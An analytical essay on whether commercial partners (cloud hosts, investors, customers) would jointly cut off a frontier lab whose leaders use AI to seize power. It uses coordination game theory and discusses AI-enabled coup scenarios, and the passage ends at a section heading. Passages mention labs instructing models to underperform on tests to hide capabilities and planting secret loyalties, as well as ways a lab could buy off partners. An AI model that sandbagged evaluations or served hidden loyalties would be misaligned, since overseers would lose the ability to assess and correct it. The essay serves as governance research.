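# Would a rogue AI lab's cloud providers, investors and customers withdraw together?

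## The claim that commercial partners would stop a rogue lab

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They depend heavily on cloud providers to run many of the data centres where they train and operate their models, on investors and lenders for funding, and on customers for revenue. Some researchers worry that a lab's leaders could use its models to seize political power. One argument against this worry is that the lab's commercial partners would cut it off, and it could not get far without them. That argument holds only if enough partners would leave at about the same time, even though each could profit by staying.

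Suppose a lab rents computing capacity from four cloud providers, has a dozen large investors and sells to thousands of companies. Its chief executive and a few colleagues start using the newest model, which nobody else may use, to prepare a takeover of the government. The model searches military networks for weaknesses and identifies emergency powers that might give the takeover legal cover. An employee tells a journalist. Each cloud provider then has to decide whether to shut off the lab's servers, each investor whether to send the next instalment of funding, and each customer whether to stop using software its staff rely on every day. None of them knows what the others will do. The first provider to act gives up a large account, which the other three would gladly take.

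A rogue lab is a frontier lab whose leaders are using its AI to seize power illegitimately. Its partners are the outside firms it depends on for computing capacity, money or revenue. Withdrawal means that a partner ends or suspends its supply, funding or purchases in order to stop the lab, so dropping the lab over an unpaid bill doesn't count. Defection means staying with the lab, or joining it, while others withdraw. Backfilling means taking over the business that a withdrawing partner gave up, and both existing partners and newcomers can do it. There appears to be plenty of computing capacity for backfilling. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the labs' share of the world's AI computing power at less than half, though others may already be using the rest.

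### Why researchers take such an attempt seriously

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems that obeyed one person could do their jobs, refusing would no longer stop that person, and strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force. The argument concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed when the paper was written, better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. The paper lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup.

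One of their scenarios describes a company's coup. A lab automates its own research, replaces its employees and within months invents years' worth of new technology. Customers and investors provide trillions of dollars, which pay for factories and the general-purpose robots later used in the coup. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, neutralises key officials and declares himself acting head of state.

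There are few historical precedents. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson cited the American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a "banana republic", but he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to take over a country. He gave two reasons. Weapons need soldiers to operate them, and soldiers are committed to the rule of law. A state also buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and having only one, two or three leading AI companies would weaken the second.

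Nobody knows how likely any of this is. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives guesses ranging from 2% to 20% for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI systems do not take over themselves. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, considers a nearer-term risk. It argues that a model like Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release, reduces the "minimum viable coalition" needed for targeted disruption. Such disruption falls well short of seizing a state, but a plot that needs fewer accomplices leaves fewer people in a position to refuse.

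### The argument in five premises

Davidson also supplies the sort of history that makes the commercial argument attractive. After a military coup in Ghana, he told AXRP, dissatisfaction spread so widely through society that the new rulers ended up handing power back to a more democratic government. They had the guns, and it was not enough, because the country could not function unless other people played along. A lab's partners might have the same hold over its leaders. Spelled out, the argument runs:

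1. The lab needs its partners. Without their computing capacity, money and custom it could not carry the attempt through.
2. The partners would learn of the attempt while they could still stop it.
3. Each partner would prefer that the attempt fail.
4. Enough partners would withdraw, and soon enough.
5. The lab's leaders foresee all this, and so they refrain.

The fourth premise is the one under test. The test takes the other four as given, although none of them is safe.

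Labs plausibly need their hosts today. According to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026), companies like Anthropic and OpenAI use partnership deals to buy reserved chip capacity, network bandwidth and storage rather than data-centre real estate, so someone else controls the building. The frontier labs at Google and Meta are less dependent on outside hosts, because their parent companies own roughly a third of the world's AI computing power, on Epoch AI's estimate. The argument therefore fits labs that rent, but even they might stop needing their partners at some point, as the company with the robot factories does. Davidson qualifies the Ghanaian example in a similar way, adding that AI could replace the people whose cooperation the officers lacked.

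It is less certain that partners would discover the plot in time. Forethought warns that leaders could conceal how good their models are, even by instructing a model to do badly on tests, and noted in 2025 that no rule required labs to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally. The AI Futures Project assumes in its scenario that nobody catches the coup in progress. But secrecy is also risky for the plotters. Davidson told AXRP that a president who wants AI systems to obey him can claim a legitimate reason and act openly, whereas a company that plants a secret loyalty in its models has to fear that someone will find it years later with a better test.

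Forethought holds that a coup by a small group would be "abhorrent to almost everyone", and that even powerful people have reason to prevent one as long as they do not know who would end up in control. A partner to whom the lab promises a share of the gains might see it differently. The last premise gets some support from Forethought's view that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who act only when they see a clear chance. A threat can deter an opportunist even if it is not certain to be carried out. But it has to be credible, and a chief executive with a superhuman strategist would be unusually good at working out whether his suppliers were bluffing.

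The claim therefore depends on whether enough partners would actually withdraw. Research on coups gives a reason to doubt that wanting the lab stopped would be enough to make them act. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* for the view that soldiers facing a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters need everyone to expect them to win, so they capture radio stations. Another tactic is to call the senior commanders together, announce that all of them have already agreed, and wait for an objection that never comes. Davidson says a tenth of an army can prevail in this way over a majority that would rather keep the old government, provided the majority does not know how strong it is.

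A cloud executive who cancelled a lease would face much less danger than a colonel who defied a junta, but would still have to guess what competitors were about to do. Each company might also hold back for reasons other than fear. It might hope to leave the losses to others (free riding), or doubt that its own choice would decide the outcome (that it is pivotal).

### Accidents and quarrels with governments

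Partners may want to leave a lab that is not rogue, but how they behave in such cases is only partial evidence of how they would treat a rogue lab. If a model breaks out of its test environment and does damage, the lab's leaders want the trouble over as much as anyone does and can shut the system down themselves, so their partners do not need to force them. If a lab refuses a government's demand, for instance to lift its limits on military use, many partners may think the lab is right, and the pressure on them to leave comes from a state that can punish them if they stay. A rogue lab's leaders do not want to stop, and there may be no government telling its partners what to do.

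The partners might struggle to tell which case they were in. A rogue lab has a strong incentive to describe its first visible steps as a malfunction or a principled refusal. In Forethought's drone scenario, the open conflict begins with an attempt to break up a monopoly, and until the drones appear, a cloud provider would see only a big customer in a competition dispute.

### The published discussion of partners as a check

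Nobody appears to have published a detailed argument for or against the claim that commercial partners would restrain the leaders of a frontier lab. Forethought wants several independent parties to be able to stop a coup. Its list of those who should receive sensitive information about a lab's models includes employees, officials, legislators, safety institutes and auditors, and where possible academics, allied countries, civil society and journalists, but not cloud providers or investors. The nearest thing to a proposal about suppliers is a recommendation to encourage "vertical disintegration", for example by discouraging labs from designing their own chips. That would keep labs dependent on other firms, but it would not by itself make those firms leave.

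Elon Musk made the most direct public claim that a host could act as a check. In May 2026 his company SpaceX leased Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Musk claimed on X that SpaceX had the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models did things that hurt humanity. The press release contained no such clause, and it is unclear whether the contract does. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the posts on his weblog. In one, Musk extended the principle to AI companies in general, saying SpaceX would supply those that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* reported that in July an X user suggested to Musk that he could effectively kill Anthropic by cutting off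 its computing power.

These remarks show that people are discussing the idea of a host cutting off a lab, but they are weak evidence that hosts would restrain a rogue one. Musk's condition concerns what the AI does, so it could cover an accident as easily as a power grab, and a competitor would judge whether it had been met. He has also said that SpaceX might need the machines back if computing power became very scarce. Ending the lease for that ordinary business reason would not be a withdrawal.

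Above all, everyone in this exchange was talking about one host. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now", but he expected Anthropic to have contingency plans at three, six and twelve months. Roytburg adds that frontier labs do not usually rely on a single source for the data centres that run their products. If so, a single host can badly hurt a lab by withdrawing without stopping it.

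### Three ways a withdrawal can fail

How many have to leave depends on how much capacity the lab can spare and how much it can replace. Let C be the capacity the lab has at the start, w the amount that withdrawing hosts take away, b the amount that other hosts backfill, and K the least with which the attempt can continue. The withdrawal stops the lab if

C − w + b < K

and if this comes about before some time T, after which the lab no longer needs its partners. The same condition applies to money, with the difference that a lab can live for a while on cash in the bank.

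In a hypothetical case, four hosts each supply a lab with 25 units of compute, and its attempt needs 60. If one host leaves, the lab has 75 units and can continue. If two leave, it has 50 and must stop unless someone supplies 10 more. The lab could therefore continue after losing 50 units by replacing only 10 of them.

The condition can fail in three ways. The first is that no partner leaves, so w is zero. The partners may not believe the reports, or each may be waiting for another to leave first, and the two cases look the same from outside. Either way, the lab loses nothing, and its leaders learn that the threat was empty.

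Too few hosts may leave, in which case C − w + b stays at K or above and the attempt continues with different suppliers. The hosts that left are then worse off than if nobody had left, because they have lost the business without stopping the lab. Any partner that foresees this has a reason not to leave first.

Alternatively, enough partners may leave, but only after T. The SpaceX lease illustrates how this could happen, although accounts of its length conflict. The Miami Herald describes a deal that runs through 2029. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes Musk as saying that it is a base lease of 180 days, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, and he promises Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". Those terms would be slow against a rogue lab. The company in Forethought's scenario makes years' worth of inventions in months,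 and three months' notice might cover much of that period. An emergency right to reclaim the machines would be faster, if the contract contains one and the host is willing to use it based on early and disputed reports. Departures spread over a year would also give the lab time, because it could look for a replacement for each host before the next one left.

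## Why partners who all want a lab stopped may still stay

Even if every partner believes the reports and wants the attempt to fail, too few may leave. Olson (1965) gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that people who share an interest often won't act on it, even if they are all rational and would all gain from acting together. A rogue lab's defeat would benefit every cloud provider, including any that had kept supplying it. A provider that stays therefore gets the same protection as one that leaves, and it also keeps the account.

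Olson made exceptions for small groups and for groups whose members face coercion or private rewards. He would have called four or five hosts an "intermediate" group, small enough that each member notices what the others do, but in which no member gains enough to do the whole job alone. He thought such a group might get what it wants, but never without some coordination. A lab's thousands of customers are closer to what he called a "latent" group, in which no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so nobody has a reason to contribute.

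Free riding is only one reason to stay. A cloud provider may also stay because it expects the others to, in which case leaving would lose it the account without stopping the lab. *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a free rider problem can exist without any free riders, because if nobody contributes there is nothing to free ride on. How much each reason matters depends on how a departure affects the lab.

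### Three games the hosts might be playing

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all cooperated. Hosts would be in this position if every departure slowed the lab a little and no number of departures stopped it outright. Suppose each of four hosts would lose 100 from a successful seizure and 10 from leaving, and each departure lowers the seizure's chance of success by 5 percentage points. Leaving would reduce a host's expected loss from a seizure by 5, which is less than the 10 it would lose by leaving, so each host stays. If all four left, however, each would lose 10 but reduce its expected loss from a seizure by 20.

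If the lab can carry on with just one host, a withdrawal works only if every host leaves. The hosts are then in an assurance game, where leaving makes sense for a host that expects all the others to go and is a waste otherwise. No host can free ride, because any host that stays keeps the lab running. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes David Hume's example of two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own together. Each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could never carry out such a project, since each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

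A lab will often need more than one host but fewer than all of them. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied the general form of this case, a threshold public good. Each member of a group can make a fixed contribution, and the group gets the good only if enough members contribute. They found an equilibrium in which exactly the required number contribute, meaning that no member would gain by changing only their own choice.

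If a lab needs some minimum amount of computing power to operate, its cloud providers are in a threshold game, unless the minimum is so low that all of them must leave to stop it. The prisoner's dilemma fits better when each provider's departure only slows the lab down.

### Four hosts, of which three must leave

In the earlier example, the lab rents 25 units of compute from each of four hosts and needs 60 for its attempt. We assume that two remaining hosts could supply the missing 10 units, but one remaining host could not supply the missing 35. The attempt then fails if at least three hosts withdraw.

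A host loses 10 in business if it leaves, and every host loses 100 (H below) if a seizure succeeds. The hosts decide at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. The table shows the result for one host, depending on how many of the other three leave. Its last column adds a gain of 4 from backfilling, explained later.

| Other hosts that leave | This host leaves | This host stays | This host stays and can backfill |
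|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −110 | −100 | −100 |
| 1 | −110 | −100 | −96 |
| 2 | −10 | −100 | −96 |
| 3 | −10 | 0 | 4 |

Without backfilling, nobody leaving is an equilibrium, because each host loses 100 if all stay and would lose 110 if it left alone. This outcome is a disaster for all four. Exactly three leaving is also an equilibrium. The three that leave lose 10 each, but any of them that went back would lose 100. The fourth loses nothing, so it has no reason to leave. All four leaving is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could stay and lose nothing instead of 10.

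The good outcome therefore always includes a free rider, and each host would like to be the one. Unless they can agree on which of them stays, they have to guess. Suppose each leaves with the same probability p. A host is pivotal if exactly two of the other three leave. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of being pivotal is 3p²(1−p). Leaving and staying are equally good when this chance, multiplied by the loss that a pivotal host prevents, equals the cost of leaving:

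3p²(1−p)H = 10

With H = 100, the equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, p ≈ 0.20 and p ≈ 0.96. Each is what game theorists call a symmetric mixed equilibrium. At least three of the four hosts leave with probability 4p³(1−p) + p⁴, which is about 3% at the lower solution and 99% at the higher one. So with costs and stakes unchanged, the four hosts may almost never stop the lab or almost always stop it, depending only on what they expect of one another.

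Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, explain which of these equilibria is likely to last. The higher one and the one in which nobody leaves are both stable. The lower one is unstable, which makes it a tipping point. If each host thinks each of the others is slightly more than 20% likely to leave, leaving becomes worthwhile for every host, and the probability rises towards 96%. If they think it slightly less likely than that, the probability falls to zero.

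Nöldeke and Peña also show that a larger group is less likely to succeed, even in its best symmetric equilibrium, if the number of contributors required stays the same. Adding a fifth host to the example while still requiring three departures lowers the chance of stopping the lab from 99% to about 97%. The drop is small but surprising, since the larger group has more hosts that could leave.

The example is pessimistic in one respect, because the hosts would stop the lab if they decided one after another, in public, once each and in a known order. The first could safely stay. The other three would then know that the seizure would succeed unless all of them left, and each would leave in turn, sure that the next would follow. But real hosts can put off the decision, so no host ever knows for certain that others have decided to stay and that its own departure is needed to stop the lab. The example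 also leaves out the effect of years of dealings between the same companies, which might make a host more reluctant to let the others down.

### What backfilling adds

Now suppose that any host that stays after another leaves gains 4 from the business the other gave up. A pivotal host still loses 10 by leaving, but if it stays, it now gains 4 and loses H. It therefore leaves only if H exceeds 14, up from 10. With H at 100, the tipping point rises only from 20% to about 23%, and in the higher equilibrium the hosts still stop the lab about 98% of the time.

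Backfilling does much more damage by supplying the lab with capacity. Two departures would be enough to stop the lab if no host could add capacity, but all four hosts would have to leave if a single remaining host could replace the other three. The following table shows what a host has to believe about the others for leaving to be worth the cost, assuming H is 100 and backfilling brings no profit.

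| Hosts that must leave | A host leaves if it thinks each of the others has this chance of leaving |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 54% |
| 2 | between 4% and 80% |
| 3 | between 20% and 96% |
| 4 | above 46% |

A host stays if it puts the chance of the others leaving above the upper limits, because it expects them to stop the lab without its help. It also stays if it puts that chance below the lower limits, because it expects the lab to survive even if it leaves. When the hosts have no spare capacity, the lab is in danger even if they hardly trust one another, since a 4% chance of the others leaving is enough to make leaving worthwhile. When any one host has enough spare capacity to rescue the lab, leaving is worthwhile only if each host thinks the others are about as likely to leave as to stay. Spare capacity matters more here than the profit from renting it out.

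This would change again if the hosts differed in size. A host that supplied 45 of the lab's 100 units could bring the lab below 60 by leaving alone, provided nobody replaced those units. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the benefit by itself, and he presumed that such groups usually succeed. He also described what he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Here, the smaller hosts could keep the lab as a customer and leave the largest to bear the whole cost of withdrawing.

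Palfrey and Rosenthal considered a rule that would help the hosts, under which contributors get a refund if too few others contribute. In the four-host example, a host that left in vain would get its account back, so it would have nothing to lose by leaving early, and the tipping point at 20% would disappear. A host would have reason to leave if there were any chance that exactly two others would, unless it thought each of the other three was more than 96% likely to leave. In practice, a host could hardly rely on a refund, because a competitor would probably be running the lab's models by the time a withdrawal had clearly failed.

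### Whether the stakes are too high for free riding

One might object that the example works only because H is so small. A cloud contract seems trivial next to the loss of constitutional government, and a company that would give up 10 to prevent a loss of 100 would surely give up 10 to prevent a loss of 10,000. Its executives would also have to live under the new regime, which could seize the company whenever it liked.

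The objection is right about a host that knows it is pivotal. Such a host can't free ride, and a larger H, the harm a successful seizure does to each host, makes leaving more attractive. A larger H also lowers the tipping point. When H is 1,000, a host leaves once it thinks the others are about 6% likely to go, and when H is 10,000, it leaves at about 2%. Olson likewise expected groups to do better if they wanted something very valuable in relation to its cost.

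But "nobody leaves" remains an equilibrium however large H becomes. A host that leaves by itself prevents nothing, so it still suffers all of H and also loses the 10. High stakes make hosts want to act together, but don't assure any of them that the others will act. The objection doesn't address this part of the problem, which arises even if the hosts aren't greedy.

The example also assumes that the hosts know a seizure is under way, but early on they would not. If a pivotal host gives probability q to the reports being true, it can expect to prevent a loss of qH by leaving. Without backfilling, it leaves only if qH exceeds 10, so with H at 100 it must think a seizure more than 10% likely. Backfilling raises this threshold to 14%.

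That requirement applies to a host that knows it is pivotal, and most would not know. For a host unsure of what the others will do, the chance of being pivotal is 3p²(1−p), which peaks at 4/9, or about 44%, when p is two thirds. The mixed equilibria therefore exist only if 4/9 of qH is at least 10, which means qH must be at least 22.5. With H at 100, the hosts must think a seizure at least 22.5% likely, or about 31% if they could also profit from backfilling. Between 10% and 22.5%, three hosts could still leave by arrangement if they knew which one was to stay, but none would leave without an arrangement.

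Above that level, doubt still makes the hosts less likely to stop the lab. If they put the chance of a seizure at 30%, the tipping point is about 45% instead of 20%, and even in the higher equilibrium they stop the lab only about 88% of the time.

How much this weakens the objection depends on how large H is. If a host would lose a thousand times as much from a seizure as from leaving, a 1% suspicion is easily enough for a pivotal host, and under mutual doubt the threshold is only 0.225%. Someone who thinks the loss is that great can reasonably say that weak evidence should be enough, but must also accept that hosts would then leave over many false alarms, since a 1% suspicion is wrong 99 times in 100. A host that dropped innocent customers so readily would soon have trouble finding new ones, so it would probably demand stronger evidence than the calculation requires. It might get this evidence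 only after the lab had stopped needing its hosts.

The lab can also shift the figures in its favor, for instance by paying hosts to stay. H is only the loss to the host, which may be much smaller than the loss to the country. A cloud company that expected to keep selling computing power to the new rulers might estimate H to be lower than its employees would.

### Departures that discourage and encourage others

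So far we have assumed that the hosts decide at the same time. If some leave first, their departure can either strengthen or weaken the remaining hosts' reasons to stay.

Backfilling gives the remaining hosts a reason to stay each time one leaves. When one of the four hosts leaves, the other three can divide its 25 units of business, getting just over 8 each. After a second departure, two hosts could divide 50 units, 25 each, and after a third the last host could bid for all 75. It might not have the machines, but if it did, a desperate customer would probably pay well for them. Resentment may add to the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the wish not to be a "sucker", someone whose efforts others free-ride on, and says it can deter people from contributing even when the cost would not. A chief executive might refuse to hand an account to a rival for this reason alone.

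Departures can also encourage others by making it easier to justify leaving. The first host to leave has to explain to its shareholders and other customers why it broke with a large client over a newspaper story, while the third can say it is doing what the industry has done. A host also sees things about the lab that outsiders don't, so a competitor may treat its departure as evidence and raise its estimate of q. The evidence is weaker if the host might have wanted its machines back for ordinary business reasons.

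In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such influences add up. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. He then changed the threshold of 1 to 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in, because everyone else now needs at least two others to act first.

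Each of the four hosts has a threshold, which is the number of other hosts that must leave before it will. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and 3, all four leave. If they are 0, 2, 2 and 3, only one leaves and the lab continues, even though the hosts are almost as willing to act as in the first case. Backfilling could turn the first case into the second by leading just one host to wait for two departures instead of one.

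A cascade also needs somebody with a threshold of 0, and no host in the four-host example has one, because a host that expects to leave alone always does better by staying. The first host to leave would need another motive, such as strong convictions, a legal worry or an account small enough to give up easily. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than those with it, because they have more to lose by being among only a few strikers. A host that depends on the lab for much of its revenue is in a similar position.

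Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group does. If every host stayed, some might still want the lab stopped. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with shifting attention from a group's average interest in acting to how that interest is distributed. A survey showing strong average support for withdrawal among a lab's hosts would therefore be little help in predicting whether they would withdraw.

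### Why a run on a lab is possible

Granovetter's rioters join because a crowd makes it safer to act, whereas people join a bank run because waiting becomes dangerous. Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) models a bank that puts its depositors' money into long projects but promises to pay anyone who asks for it early. The bank pays people in the order they arrive until its money runs out.

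Suppose 100 people deposit 1 each in a bank. The bank promises 1.1 to anyone who withdraws early, and it invests in projects that return 1.5 per unit if they run to the end but only 1 if it ends them early. If only the half who need their money early withdraw, the bank pays them 55 and keeps the remaining 45 invested. The patient half then get 1.35 each, so they are right to wait. But if everyone withdraws at once, the bank can pay only about 90 people in full, and most of the rest get nothing. A patient depositor who expects a run should therefore join it, even if the bank was sound before it. Both outcomes are equilibria, and Diamond and Dybvig say that almost anything could cause the shift from one to the other.

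Some of a lab's partners could be in the same position. A host that bills in arrears, or a supplier that has built equipment for the lab on credit, loses money if it is still waiting for payment when the lab fails. Once such partners expect others to leave, they gain nothing by staying, so they are no longer tempted to free ride. This is true even if they don't believe there is a plot. Leaving to save their money isn't a withdrawal, but it still reduces the lab's capacity.

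The analogy with a bank run has limits. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* describes a first-mover advantage in a run, since those who reach the bank first get paid in full. But a host whose customer pays on time loses good business by leaving first. It also owns its machines and can rent them to someone else if the lab fails, so it has less to fear from being late than a depositor. Runs are therefore more likely against a lab that is short of cash than against one with cash in reserve. Diamond and Dybvig show that deposit insurance can prevent a run by removing the reason to hurry, and a rich backer who guaranteed the lab's debts could do much the same.

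A run is also a clumsy way to stop a rogue lab. It can bring down a healthy bank, so it could also bring down an innocent lab after a false rumour.

### Private doubts and public news

Hosts would rarely have the same information. One might have noticed odd activity on its servers, while another had heard only that its rival was worried. The branch of game theory called global games studies players who each have slightly different information. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, start with two people deciding whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does, and not investing pays nothing. If both know θ exactly, and it lies between 0 and 1, both investing and both holding back are equilibria.

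If each person instead has a private estimate of θ that may be slightly wrong, only one equilibrium remains, however small the errors are. In it, each person invests if their own estimate is above one half. Someone whose estimate is exactly one half thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, and so expects the other to invest with a probability of only 50%. With many players, each acts as if every possible share of the others were equally likely to invest.

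This reasoning can raise the hosts' threshold for leaving fourfold. If the lab can survive with any one of the four hosts, all four must leave to stop it. If they all knew that they had the same evidence, they could all leave whenever qH was above 10. With small private doubts, a host on the borderline treats zero, one, two and three other departures as equally likely. It therefore sees only a one-in-four chance that the other three will all leave, so qH must exceed 40 before it leaves. With H at 100, it must think a seizure 40% likely instead of 10%, even though no host seriously doubts the facts.

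One of the result's two assumptions is that, at some strength of evidence, a host would leave whatever the others did. The four-host example has no such threshold, so its hosts might all stay however strong the evidence became. A law requiring hosts to cut off a lab in clear cases could create one, and so could engineers who would refuse to keep the servers running. Either could matter even if the evidence never became that strong. A host that saw fairly strong evidence would have to allow for the chance that another had seen decisive evidence, which would make leaving less risky.

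The other assumption is that leaving becomes more attractive as more hosts leave. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* notes that the general result for games with many players and many actions was proved for cases where this holds. But if three departures are enough to stop the lab, a fourth host has no reason to leave, and the chance to profit by replacing departed hosts can make staying more attractive even earlier. The figure of 40 is therefore most reliable where every host must leave and none can profit from the others' departure.

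Morris and Shin explain that a public announcement can move people more than its content seems to justify, because each person learns something about the facts and also learns that everyone else has heard the same thing. If four hosts were warned privately, each might still wonder about the other three. A televised hearing with the same evidence would remove much of that doubt. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* adds that public signals such as market prices can make more than one outcome possible again. Publicity therefore gives the hosts a chance to leave together but doesn't ensure that they take it. The lab can use publicity too, for example by announcing new contracts with two of its hosts on the morning of the hearing.

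## How a lab could keep enough partners on its side

In the four-host example, the lab has done little except wait for its hosts to decide. Its leaders, like the hosts, would know that three departures would stop the lab, so they need to keep only two of the four. Economists have studied how one company can exploit a group in this position.

### A seller that signs up only some of its customers

Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, asked whether a monopoly could keep out a competitor by getting customers to promise not to buy from the competitor. They called such contracts "naked" because their only purpose is to exclude a rival. Aaron Director and Edward Levi had argued in 1956 that the contracts could not be profitable. A monopoly price costs customers more than it earns the seller, so the seller cannot afford to compensate them for giving up the chance of a lower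 price.

Rasmusen and colleagues replied that one customer's refusal is often not enough to bring in a competitor. Suppose there are 100 customers and a competitor needs 15 of them to cover its costs. If 86 sign exclusive contracts with the existing seller, only 14 are left and the competitor stays out. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, and so will sign without being paid, even though all 100 would be better off if they all refused.

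The seller can do better by approaching customers one at a time. In another of their examples, the seller needs 90 of 100 customers to sign to keep its monopoly, which would earn it 10 from each customer and cost each customer 14. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it stands to earn. But it could afford to pay 70 of them, for 980. It would then be worth paying 280 for the last 20 signatures, because the seller would earn 300 from the 30 customers who hadn't yet signed. Customers can foresee this, and they know that if one of them refuses, the seller will just pay somebody else. So every customer signs for nothing, including the first 70, as long as the seller could afford to pay them.

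Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston corrected parts of this analysis in 2000 and drew attention to a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which the seller pays some customers in full so that the rest have no reason to hold out. In their reply, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stressed that such exclusion is normally unprofitable and works only under limited conditions.

### What four hosts would cost

A rogue lab wants its hosts to keep supplying it rather than to refuse somebody else, but the arithmetic is similar. A pivotal host gives up 10 by leaving but avoids a loss of 100, so it stays only if the lab pays it at least 90. It could ask for much more, up to the value the lab's leaders place on success. A host that expects two others to stay asks for no payment, because leaving would cost it 10 without changing the outcome.

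Suppose the hosts can agree on which three of them will leave. How much the lab must spend to prevent this depends on how it makes its offers.

| How the lab makes its offers | What it must be able to pay | What it ends up paying |
|---|---|---|
| The same offer to all four at once | 360 | 360 |
| Offers to only two, at once | 180 | 180 |
| Offers to one after another, in public | 90 | 0 |

If the lab offers every host the same amount and that amount is below 90, three hosts can still leave. If it pays two hosts 90 each, they stay, and the other two then have no reason to leave.

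The last row works like the seller's example. Suppose one host has stayed, two have left and one has yet to decide. That last host is pivotal, so the lab pays it 90. The host before it knows that if it leaves, the lab will just pay the last one, so it stays for nothing. The first host can't stop the lab by leaving either, because the lab would then pay the second host 90 and could get one of the others free. All four therefore stay, and none is paid. Without payments, hosts that decided in public and in a known order would have stopped the lab. They don't stop it if they all know that it can and will pay 90.

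*Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (2014) supports part of this. In its experiments, sellers who approached buyers one at a time shut out a competitor significantly more often than sellers who made all their offers at once.

### Hosts that are harder to buy

The lab can keep enough hosts cheaply because it can survive without some of them. If losing any one host were enough to stop it, the lab would have to pay all four, a total of 360, whatever order it chose.

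Approaching hosts one after another also helps the lab only if each host can see what the earlier ones did. Rasmusen and colleagues point out that buyers who don't know what earlier buyers did are in the same position as buyers who all decide at once. The lab would therefore want to advertise the hosts it had signed while hiding why it was so anxious to sign them.

Communication among the hosts is a greater danger to the lab. Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion unlikely where customers can easily talk to one another, and suggested that a seller might prevent this by making sudden offers with short deadlines. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested the point with people playing buyers and sellers. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting the buyers talk made exclusion less likely, even though, according to the paper's working version, nothing they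 said was binding. But when buyers could talk, sellers succeeded more often if they could offer different buyers different terms. A lab could do this because it negotiates with each host separately. Three hosts that had bound themselves to leave together would be better protected, since the lab would also have to offer enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking their agreement. If all three would refuse any payment, the lab could not keep them this way.

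The figure of 90 is also only as realistic as the loss of 100 it is based on. If each host would lose 10,000 from a seizure, a pivotal host that was sure of the facts would want a payment of 9,990 to stay. The lab would have to convince everyone that it could pay that much, and it could probably do so only by promising a share of what it was about to seize.

### Joining the side that seems to be winning

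Some hosts might stay without an offer because they expected the lab to win. Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether states faced with a rising power join forces against it (balancing) or join it (bandwagoning). Stephen Walt argued that balancing is much more common. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that Walt had looked only at states under threat. In his account, many states join a rising power because they want a share of the spoils, not out of fear. He compared them to jackals following a lion. In 1670, for example, Charles II of England agreed to join Louis XIV's attack on the Dutch in exchange for territory and £225,000 a year. Sometimes the aggressor is so strong that it doesn't need active help, and it lets the other state take something in return for a promise not to join the other side. A rogue lab would want roughly the same promise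 from a host.

Schweller expected satisfied states to defend the existing order and dissatisfied ones to follow a challenger. If companies behave the same way, a hyperscaler that earns large profits under present laws is less likely to side with the lab than a newer host with heavy debts, which might see the lab's victory as a chance to overtake its rivals. If larger hosts withdrew, one willing newcomer could replace them if it had enough spare machines.

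The parallel has limits. Walt examined whether economic and military aid had won the superpowers allies in the Middle East, and found little support for the idea, as Schweller acknowledges. States also have no police or courts above them, whereas a company that helps a coup risks prosecution if the coup fails. Finally, partners that stay for profit are not loyal. Schweller describes how states "pile on" to the winning side once a war is nearly decided, as Portugal and Savoy did when they deserted Louis XIV. A lab that began to look like the loser could lose these partners just as quickly.

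### Making success look settled

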